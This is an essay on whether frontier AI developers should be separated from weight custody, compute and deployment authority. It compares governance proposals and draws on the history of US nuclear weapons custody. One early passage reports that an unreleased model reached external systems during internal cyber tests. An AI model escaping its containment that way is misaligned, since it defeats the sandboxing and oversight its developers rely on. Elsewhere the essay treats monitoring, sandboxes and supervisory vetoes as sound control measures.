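# Should frontier AI developers be barred from controlling deployment, compute and security assets?

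## The four kinds of control and who holds them now

Frontier AI developers are the companies and public bodies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Three American firms stand out in late 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose research arm Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each trains its own models, guards them against theft and decides who may use them. Each also directs the use of a vast amount of computing equipment. Google owns most of its equipment, while the other two rent most of theirs.

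Some proposals for governing AI would move one or more of these functions from the developer to a separate institution and bar the developer from holding them. "Controlling an AI model" covers at least four different powers, and a company can lose one and keep the rest, so it helps to see where each arises in the life of a single model.

### From training run to customer

**Research and training** covers the work of building a model and the decisions involved, including what to train, how large to make it, which abilities to reward and when to stop. A developer's researchers gather text, code and other data, choose a design and start a training run, in which many thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model predicts its data well. They then train the model further with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and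 the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

These decisions carry risk before any customer sees the model. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By late September, the company had said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation.

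The training run produces a set of files containing the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. **Custody** is physical and technical possession of the weights, including the power to copy, move, lock or delete them. Weights are the most obvious of a developer's security assets, which also include training secrets, undisclosed software or cryptographic weaknesses that models have found, and the systems that guard all of these.

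In practice, custody means controlling who can access the model's weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, describes fairly typical measures. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access, screens its staff, and runs models in sealed environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. But the weights have to be loaded into the memory of the machines that run the model, and encryption in storage and in transit does not by itself protect them there. A developer that rents its machines therefore keeps a working copy of its most valuable asset on another company's premises.

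Control of **compute**, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models, can be split among companies. One may own the chips, another may run the building, and a third may choose what the chips work on. At a New Mexico site still under construction, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips across several suppliers' clouds, as Forlini (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The customer therefore chooses what the chips work on, but the supplier can end the contract or decline to renew it. SpaceX supplies Anthropic, and either company may end their contract on 90 days' notice, under terms that Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus.

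The last kind of control is **deployment authority**, the power to decide who may use a model, for what and from when. It covers both internal and external use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets different protections for each. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a sealed software environment. Before and during internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its makers intend) and monitors it closely. Once the public has access, misuse at scale also becomes a concern.

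Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including to build the next model. It attracts much less attention than a product launch, and the rules on it are less extensive. OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to covered models deployed externally, and to those deployed internally only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. Their practices differed, with replies including "before", "after" and "partial".

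This gap matters more as models do more of the research. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, points out that all the leading laboratories plan to spend a substantial part of their compute on models that do AI research internally. It asks how outsiders would keep track of that research. An institution that controlled only public releases would have no say in it. The essay proposes regulating the laboratory as a whole rather than each model.

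External deployment gives outsiders access to the model and involves more parties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. One company can fill all of these roles, or several companies can divide them. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that Google began bringing OpenAI's models to its cloud customers in October 2026, alongside its own Gemini.

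After a model is released, someone must still decide what the AI agents built on it may do. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with software, accounts and other tools. A bank that builds one, for example, must decide whether it may move money. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the bank should have the last word because it knows the relevant contracts and regulations and answers for the result. The developer knows the model better but would hold what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang still leaves the developer with strong authority over whether a dangerous capability reaches the market, the earlier decision that proposals for separation mostly concern. Taking that decision from the developer would not settle who controls each action of each agent.

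### Who holds each function in late 2026

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, release decisions go through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. According to Wang, Anthropic's equivalent policy relies on capability thresholds that the company sets, risk reports, approval by its executives and, in some cases, outside review.

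Anthropic's corporate governance is also unusual. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to be independent and whose trustees have no financial interest in the firm. The Trust has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the board. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. These provisions determine who governs Anthropic, but they leave training, custody and release together inside the company.

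The companies differ most in compute. Besides the Oracle chips, OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, August 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A smaller contract followed, for 457 megawatts of capacity over six years (Dina, November 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic's commitments to buy compute had reached $895.4 billion by the time of its amended prospectus (Rijo, November 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

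| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Custody of weights and other security assets | OpenAI, under its own security programme (May 2026), partly on rented machines | Anthropic, partly on rented machines (October 2026) | Google |
| Compute | Rents: Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico (September 2026, Epoch AI); SB Energy leases out a campus (August 2026); TensorWave supplies more (November 2026) | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX; has begun to lease data centres of its own (October 2026, Forlini) | Owns chips and data centres, and rents some out to Anthropic (October 2026) |
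| Internal deployment | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice (May 2026) | Anthropic's executives (June 2026, Wang) | Google |
| External deployment | OpenAI's leadership; sells through all three big US clouds (October 2026, Fried) | Anthropic's executives (June 2026) | Google; sells through its own cloud (October 2026) |

The table leaves out the US government. Since June 2026 it has in practice been able to hold back an American frontier model, and it has used that power on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

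Google is by far the most integrated of the three. Other companies already own most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because the two needed more chips than they could buy, not because a regulator ordered it. These suppliers are not neutral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first. Partly for that reason, Anthropic is now moving towards more control through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure and manage sites that Anthropic leases.

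### Six remedies, from rules to break-up

Barring a company from controlling a function is the most drastic of several remedies. The others are easier to compare in a familiar setting, such as a clinic that both prescribes and sells medicines, and so earns more when its doctors prescribe more.

The mildest remedy is a conduct rule, such as requiring doctors to record a diagnosis for every prescription and the clinic to post its prices. California, New York and Illinois have conduct rules for AI that require frontier developers to write and publish safety and security frameworks.

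The next kind of control is an outside audit, such as an independent pharmacist's yearly check of a sample of the clinic's records. OpenAI started something similar in November 2026, when it brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The Hyperdimensional essay goes further and proposes that the government license the auditors. It concedes as a weakness that the auditors would at first check each laboratory against rules the laboratory wrote for itself, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write better ones.

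Under licensing, the clinic keeps its stock and its counter but may not sell a medicine until a health authority approves it. Hyperdimensional regards the federal interventions of June 2026 as a de facto licensing regime, and a bad one, because no developer could find out what the requirements were. Delay is expensive because developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

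Functional separation keeps units apart within a single firm. Under this rule, a clinic's owner could keep its pharmacy but would have to run it as a separate unit, with its own staff, records and pay, so that the doctors never see what their prescriptions earn. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a little like this, but it falls well short because its members are company leaders and the executives above them can reject its advice.

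Under legal separation, the pharmacy becomes a company with its own directors and accounts, but the clinic's owner still holds the shares. OpenAI has a subsidiary like this, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. However, this arrangement divides responsibility by territory rather than separating training from release.

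Full separation of ownership would bar AI developers from owning deployment, compute or security assets, just as a rule could bar people who prescribe drugs from owning pharmacies. Compute is already separated in this way in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips instead of the developer, but a contract created that arrangement and another contract could undo it.

Structural separation is a rule that forbids one organisation to hold two functions. Legally required full separation of ownership is the clear example. Conduct rules, audits and licences, however strict, don't qualify because they regulate how the developer performs a function but let it keep that function. Functional and legal separation are weaker than ownership separation. Both reorganise the firm, but an owner who appoints the managers and sets the budget still controls the function. Legal separation amounts to a structural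 bar only if the law also removes the owner's power to direct the subsidiary.

### Taking a function away and giving it to someone

If developers lose a function, someone else must take it over. That could be a government agency, a regulated utility, a nonprofit, an international body or another company, and each has its own interests and weaknesses. Somebody could consistently think that Anthropic has too much at stake to judge its own releases and still prefer Anthropic to every available replacement. This difficulty already exists with compute, because much of the compute Anthropic uses but does not own belongs to Google, which sells a rival model.

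The basic case for splitting control starts with the developer's conflict of interest. A developer spends enormous sums on a model and recovers most of that money only by releasing it, and the people who judge whether it is safe to release work for the people who need the revenue. A separate body would not have that stake. Also, if different institutions hold the weights, the computers and the power to release, then a reckless launch, a theft by an insider or a power grab by a company's leaders has to get past people who do not report to those responsible, and any one of them can refuse.

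The basic case against splitting control is that it gives decisions about a model to people who usually understand its failings less well than those who trained it. Every transfer between institutions also takes time, which matters when a rival will not wait or when defenders need a new model to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. A veto can stop an urgent fix as easily as a reckless release. If something goes wrong, the developer can blame the custodian, the custodian can blame the body that approved the release, and the public may find that nobody was in charge of the whole process.

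## Proposals to divide frontier AI among separate institutions

People want to divide frontier AI among several institutions for two different reasons. Some worry about market power and want to stop a few companies from using their dominance in one product market to dominate the next. Others worry about catastrophe and want to stop any single organisation from both building a dangerous model and deciding what happens to it. The first group looks mostly to railways and electricity for precedents, the second mostly to nuclear energy and banking, and they would divide the industry at different points.

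### Separating the layers of the industry

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the most detailed competition case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide AI into four layers, each of which depends on the one below: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that uses a GPT model, which runs in a cloud such as Microsoft's on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud layer and also have interests in the layers above it.

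Narechania and Sitaraman would forbid a cloud company to do business in those higher layers. They draw on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred US railways from carrying the goods of companies they had a stake in, with an exception for one commodity. A railway that owned a coal mine had reason to give its own coal the best service, and a cloud company with its own AI model has a similar reason to favour that model when chips run short. Under separation, the cloud company would sell computing capacity as a commodity, like electricity, to anyone who wanted to build on it. Regulators could leave chips and cloud together if they decided that one firm does both better.

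Narechania and Sitaraman reject the complaint that AI changes too fast for rules like this. They argue that the products change quickly but the layers don't, and that waiting gives the dominant companies time to entrench themselves.

Applied today, the rule would make Google give up either its cloud business or Gemini. It would change much less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already rent most of their machines. All three developers would still train their models, guard the weights and decide on releases.

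A separated cloud company could still turn a customer away or quote a prohibitive price, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add non-discrimination rules requiring it to publish its prices and offer every customer the same terms. They consider such rules second best on their own because they are hard to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden line of business, but to enforce equal treatment it has to audit the company's conduct or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to upset their supplier.

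Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose a non-discrimination rule between models and applications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could keep their own applications, but they could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality against other companies that build on their models, or use those companies' data to copy their products. In mid-2025, for example, Anthropic cut off Claude from Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company becoming tied to a rival. Their rule, which Congress or state legislatures could pass, would make such a cutoff illegal. The EU's Digital Markets Act already prohibits similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

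Enforcement is the weak point of these proposals, and safety concerns make it harder. A developer may have good reason to cut off a customer whose users are misusing a model, but it could also cite misuse as a pretext for hurting a competitor. A regulator would have to tell the difference, probably with less information than the developer.

*A critique of the call for public AI*, a 2024 blog post by someone who works in AI infrastructure, disputes the railway analogy while arguing against a similar proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The critic argues that railways and coal are each useful to many other industries, whereas a data centre is useless without AI chips and the chips are useless without a model to train. The critic adds that utilities serve customers in one place, while an AI company can move to a country with lighter rules.

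The argument about usefulness is weaker than it seems, because two things can have different owners even if each is useless without the other, as the chips and models at OpenAI's New Mexico site do. Relocation is a more serious problem, at least for a country that acts alone.

### Public laboratories and regulated utilities

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would also separate computing from model-building, but would put both under public ownership. They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can make lasting profits, because a frontier model is expensive to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models from China and elsewhere. If investors come to agree and the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over both and split each in two.

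Schneier and Sanders would give "product innovation" to public laboratories overseen by Congress, similar to the national laboratories that developed nuclear power. "Compute operations" would go to locally or regionally owned utilities, which would sell access across the country. Regulators would limit what the utilities charged while letting them raise enough money to build. Schneier and Sanders are more interested in what the models are for than in fair competition. A public laboratory could refuse advertisers' money and train only on properly licensed data. It could also avoid the waste of several companies training nearly the same model.

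The strongest objection to a public AI laboratory is staffing. The critic of public AI says that the government can't buy its way to expertise, and that there is no such thing as "more affordable mission-driven staff" in this field. Schneier and Sanders reply that pay should match the civil service and that anyone who dislikes it can leave, if the remaining private laboratories still pay more. Google might, since it has other businesses and could well survive a crash that put its two smaller rivals out of business, and it would then be hiring. A better answer is to have a contractor run the public laboratory, which would then not have to put its researchers on civil service pay. The same critic points out that the Department of Energy already relies on contractors to run its laboratories, such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge.

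Because the plan would start only after the companies had failed, it would not check their power while they prosper. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in late October 2026. Under the plan, the laboratory would build the model and the utility would run it, but Schneier and Sanders do not say which of the two could decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Training in one institution, deployment in another

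In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) starts from national security and proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models in a joint project. The project would buy the chips, build the computing cluster and train the models. It could then offer access to the models itself or transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. These bodies, which could be public agencies or private companies, would adapt the models to particular uses and sell access to them.

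Belfield compares the arrangement to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations. Inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel. A proposed International AI Agency would similarly check that licence-holders did not copy the weights or retrain the model to give it dangerous abilities.

Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, for a set period. Older chips would then pass to the licensed bodies. Companies outside the project could build smaller models or adapt the project's. Belfield would organise the project like the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and its allies share the costs, but admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

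Belfield thinks nationalising the companies would cost trillions of dollars at market prices, and that the owners would fight any cheaper option in court. Schneier and Sanders would avoid this cost by waiting for the price to collapse. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security, since more partners mean more possible spies, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

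The most serious objection is that perhaps four frontier projects would become one. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and that Congress and the courts would have to oversee the merged project. Allied governments would be a weaker check, because Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult them, although they could threaten to leave.

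The cost argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. Belfield thought that even the largest firms would have to risk their survival to build a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a trillion-dollar one would probably need a government. Anthropic's commitments alone are now close to $900 billion, though they are spread over several suppliers. The separation is also looser than the uranium comparison suggests, because one company could both help run the joint project and hold a licence to sell the result. This would bring back the conflict of interest unless the licensing rules prohibited holding both roles.

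Another way to separate training from release would let developers keep their laboratories but not the key that decrypts a model's weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes **model locking**, part of a broader plan for halting dangerous training runs. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that controls what goes in and out and encrypts any piece of the weights before it leaves the chip. Researchers could train and test the model on these chips as usual, but the files would be useless anywhere else.

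The developer would have to apply to whoever held the decryption key before releasing or moving the model. The key-holder could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Several parties could share control, so that the model stayed locked until they agreed. The key-holder would assess the risks and then supply the key or refuse.

Model locking therefore splits custody of the model itself between the developer, which holds the files, and another party, which controls whether they work outside the laboratory. This protects against theft as well as hasty release, because a thief would get only encrypted files. But governments would have to require developers to use locking chips for high-risk training, and those chips do not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that they would take one to five years of research.

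They also concede a deeper limit, that the developer can still run the model inside its own laboratory for harmful purposes. In response, they propose combining locking with caps on training computation. Caps would restrict how powerful a model the developer could build, but not what it did with the model afterwards.

It would be awkward for an outside custodian to hold the weights and give the developer access to them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out very strict protections for weights, places them in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all require direct access to the weights, so they take place within the enclaves. Other research can be done in the wider network. An outside custodian would therefore have to host a large part of the developer's daily work, and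 would need enough expertise to judge the code that the developer wanted to run there.

### A veto inside the developer

Some reformers would keep all the functions in one organisation and give someone inside it the power to stop it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to reduce the dangers if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work), but takes no position on whether a takeover would be wise.

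The main safeguard would be a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority under an Act of Congress. At each checkpoint, the project's engineers would present the board with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. The checkpoints would come before training, after its first phase, before any internal use and before the model gained access to new systems or data. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board could approve internal use for some purposes but not others. Between checkpoints, even a junior engineer could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need more senior approval.

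Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for binding powers goes further than one of its own precedents, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, has the binding powers proposed.

A single project under a single board would give a few people enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to the rest of government, but concedes that the two overlap. Fear of a foreign competitor, for instance, could affect how much risk the board would accept. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that kept refusing permission would soon test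 Congress's support for it.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar veto inside private developers. They welcome Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but point out that such evaluators can only look, warn and publish. They would make the evaluators supervisors, with independent funding and the power to stop certain actions. All the participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the supervisors, so that no laboratory paid the people who scrutinised it.

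The supervisor could block training runs above a set amount of compute, releases of models above a set capability level, and any attempt to let autonomous agents work outside a sandbox. Concerns would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, and finally to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. Whoever had the power to stop these activities would not report to the chief executive.

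Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract among laboratories and adding a statute later. They cite as a precedent New York's banks, which let their clearing house examine them, and suspend or expel those that failed, before the United States had a central bank. They acknowledge that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory told to stop years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could discourage this by refusing to deal with unsupervised laboratories. To protect the first laboratory to sign, the provisions for stopping work would take effect only when enough others had joined. Rosenbacke and colleagues still think that only legislation would bind unwilling laboratories.

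A supervisor with legal powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had been uneasy about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would also rely on the laboratory for access and for help understanding what it saw, and many qualified candidates would have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require cooling-off periods and have supervisors record their decisions not to act. They accept that these measures would reduce the dependence and make it more visible, but not remove it.

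### The case for leaving the companies whole

Bostrom, a philosopher, argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) for staying close to the present system. He would leave AGI to one or more corporations in which people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host government would regulate them and could block a product or shut down the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Company and government would both have real power, which Bostrom calls a kind of "dual veto".

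Bostrom's main argument is that company law and property rights are old, familiar and hard to overturn. A new agency or treaty organisation might take decades to build, and the people who now hold power would have little reason to agree to it. He also argues that public ownership by one country would be less fair than it sounds. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns an equal share and 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal share. Bostrom estimates that the figure for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

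Poor people own hardly any shares. Bostrom replies that they would have even less influence under any realistic alternative, and that governments and charities could buy shares for them. The Gini figures measure only ownership, and control can be far more concentrated. Anthropic's co-founders will keep their narrow majority of the general vote no matter how many foreigners buy stock, and Bostrom's own example allows for founders' shares with 1,000 votes each.

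Regulation may also be too slow if AI improves very quickly. Bostrom suggests that officials could then work inside the company, or that a public board could monitor it continuously, which comes close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

The hardest problem for Bostrom's plan is that wide shareholding gives more people a reason to oppose a halt. Bostrom sees an advantage in political and business elites owning shares, because they would defend the company against confiscation. But they might defend it just as hard against a safety order that wiped out their investment. Bostrom also suggests protecting investors from the US government by giving cryptographic keys to several countries, so that American data centres would stop working if too many of those countries withheld their approval. This differs from model locking, which uses keys to restrain the developer.

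### Two camps and a missing split

The competition and safety proposals conflict most directly over compute. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider making chip companies serve all customers equally while chips are scarce, whereas Belfield would have them sell the best chips to a single buyer. Narechania and Sitaraman also want cloud companies to be open to everyone, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to turn away laboratories that refuse supervision.

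Competition advocates generally want more AI developers and fewer refusals to supply them. Many of the safety proposals would lead to more refusals, and Belfield's proposal would also reduce the number of developers. A legislature could reconcile the two positions on cloud computing by imposing the same safety conditions on every customer, but it could not reconcile equal access to chips with exclusive chip sales.

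No proposal takes internal deployment away from the organisation that trains the model. Model locking explicitly leaves it there. The expert board comes closest to a split because it would hold a separate vote before internal use, but the project would still be using its own model. Separating training from internal deployment would be hard because researchers have to run a model to train and test it. The same model on the same machines may be tested in the morning and used to help design its successor in the afternoon. A rule would have to distinguish between these purposes, which outsiders would find much harder to check than who owns a data centre.

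| Proposal | Research and training | Custody of weights | Compute | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer separation (Narechania and Sitaraman) | Developer | Developer | Separate cloud companies | Developer | Developer |
| Non-discrimination (Ramzanali and Wheeler) | Developer | Developer | No change | Developer | Developer, with a duty to treat rivals fairly |
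| Public laboratories and utilities (Schneier and Sanders) | Public laboratories | Unassigned | Regulated utilities | Unassigned | Utilities run the models; release decision unassigned |
| Allied project (Belfield) | Joint project | Joint project; licensed bodies may receive copies | Joint project has first call on new chips | Joint project | Joint project or licensed bodies |
| Model locking (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Developer | Developer has the files; a third party has the key | No change of owner, but special chips | Developer | Developer, if the key-holder agrees |
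| Expert board (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Government project, if the board agrees | Government project | Government project | Government project, if the board agrees | Government project |
| Embedded supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Developer; supervisor can stop large runs | Developer | No change | Developer; supervisor can keep agents in the sandbox | Developer; supervisor can stop a release |
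| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Company; government can halt it | Company | Company, perhaps across several countries | Company | Company; government can block it |

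## How the United States divided the making, holding and use of nuclear weapons

Belfield, Hastings-Woodhouse, and Schneier and Sanders all base parts of their plans on nuclear policy, which is the closest thing to a test of such plans. In 1946 the United States assigned the design, possession and use of its nuclear weapons to different institutions. Over the next two decades, under presidents of both parties, it gradually stopped keeping possession separate.

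### The arrangement of 1946

The army ran the nuclear weapons program during the Second World War. In July 1945, a general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test bomb when scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the bomb, formally handed it over to the army. After the war, Congress had to decide who should keep nuclear weapons. It rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top secret study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

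The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five full-time civilian members were responsible for developing, making and holding atomic weapons. The Commission owned the bombs and the nuclear material, and the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. The armed forces had the aircraft and crews but no bombs. The president could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense".

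That clause deals with who has physical access to the weapons, which The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* distinguishes from who may order an attack. Truman had already claimed the authority to order attacks in August 1945, when, shocked by the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he stopped any further atomic bombing without his express approval (Burr, 2025). An atomic attack therefore needed a laboratory to design the bomb, a civilian agency to release it and a military crew to drop it, all under the president's direction.

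### The dispute over custody

In May 1948, military officials gave the Commission a definition of custody that included counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, lending them for training, and letting scientists study them to improve the designs.

The military wanted all this so that it could act quickly and under a single chain of command. Crews who had never handled a real bomb might fail to assemble one properly, and a commander who had to ask another agency for ammunition might lose the opening days of a war. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the armed forces' atomic weapons organisation, warned that when "two masters" control one function, an essential task can go undone because of confusion about whose job it is.

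Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied on technical grounds. The early bombs were complicated and needed regular testing by skilled people, whose findings led to better designs. He did not believe that soldiers could learn to do this testing. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, added that the forces could not rely on weapons they had no experience of handling. He was right, but they lacked it partly because the Commission kept the weapons.

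Both sides went to the White House on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Forrestal's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), a diary entry by the secretary of defense, records Lilienthal's broader argument that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because it had implications for diplomacy and the president's constitutional position. Truman said the responsibility for using the bomb was his and he intended to keep it.

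The meeting lasted fifteen minutes and went badly for the military. According to Lilienthal's *Meeting with the President* (1948), the army secretary complained that it made no sense to spend 98% of the atomic energy money on weapons and then not use them. Lilienthal, who was not a neutral witness, thought this could not have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust these men with the bomb.

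Truman turned them down. He announced on 24 July that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities", and later gave Forrestal several reasons, including public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, and the state of the world. In private, according to a remark Burr quotes, he objected that the atomic bomb was not a military weapon but was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He also told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

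### How the military acquired the stockpile

The refusal left the Commission with legal custody, but the military was already taking over the practical work. By 1950, one permanent storage site had eleven people from the Commission and about 500 from the armed forces. The military personnel inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under the Commission's supervision. The Commission had too few staff to do this work alone and did not plan to hire more. Bradbury's technical argument no longer held, and within a year at least one commissioner had come to think of civilian custody as "an empty concept".

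The first operational transfers came with the Korean War. The design of the bombs made these transfers easier to approve, because the nuclear material sat in a removable capsule and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the military keep bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The Commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to fly them out. Possession was fully separate, since neither institution held a working weapon overseas.

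The arrangement lasted less than a year. In April 1951, Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a small number of complete weapons. He telephoned the White House, but Truman had already agreed to the request by the time they met. The capsules reached Guam in late June. In 1953 Eisenhower allowed the military enough capsules to match the bombs it already had on ships and at overseas bases where the United States could decide alone.

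In 1955 Eisenhower divided custody by yield, leaving weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, with the Commission even at military bases. The Commission therefore had to post civilians at bomber bases and on warships. The secretary of defense complained that a civilian aboard ship, however well disguised, might tip off an enemy about the ship's armaments. In 1956 the two sides agreed to designate the commanding officers themselves as the Commission's custodians. The Commission kept formal custody, but a ship's captain now guarded its largest weapons on behalf of the agency that was meant to keep them out of military hands.

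Emergency procedures weakened the system further. After a practice alert in 1955 exposed serious delays, the two sides agreed that all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically, without the president's specific approval, if certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. A 1960 revision tightened this slightly by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them.

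In 1959 Eisenhower handed over all the weapons at military bases, whatever their size, which left the military holding about 82% of the stockpile. By then there were too many weapons in too many places for the old system. The stockpile had grown from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, according to the Pentagon history. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the peak at 31,255, in 1967.

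| Year | Stockpile | Who held the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The Commission held all of them |
| 1951 | 438 | The Commission held nearly all; the military had a small number on Guam |
| 1955 | 2,280 | The military held weapons of up to 600 kilotons at its bases; the Commission held the rest |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military held about 82% |
| 1966 | 31,175 | The Commission was down to about 1,800, or 6% |
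| 1967 | 31,255 | The military held all finished weapons |

The Commission did once use its position to slow the transfers. Four days before leaving office in January 1961, Eisenhower approved another large transfer. The acting chairman told Kennedy that the Commission would hold it back for a while so that the new president could review it. The commissioners worried about sending more weapons to Western Europe and about the erosion of civilian control. Kennedy approved the plan in May, but without the additional weapons meant for allied forces. The Commission released a first batch, then waited again until the White House clarified how large a reserve should stay behind.

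I count this as the best evidence that separate custody did some good.

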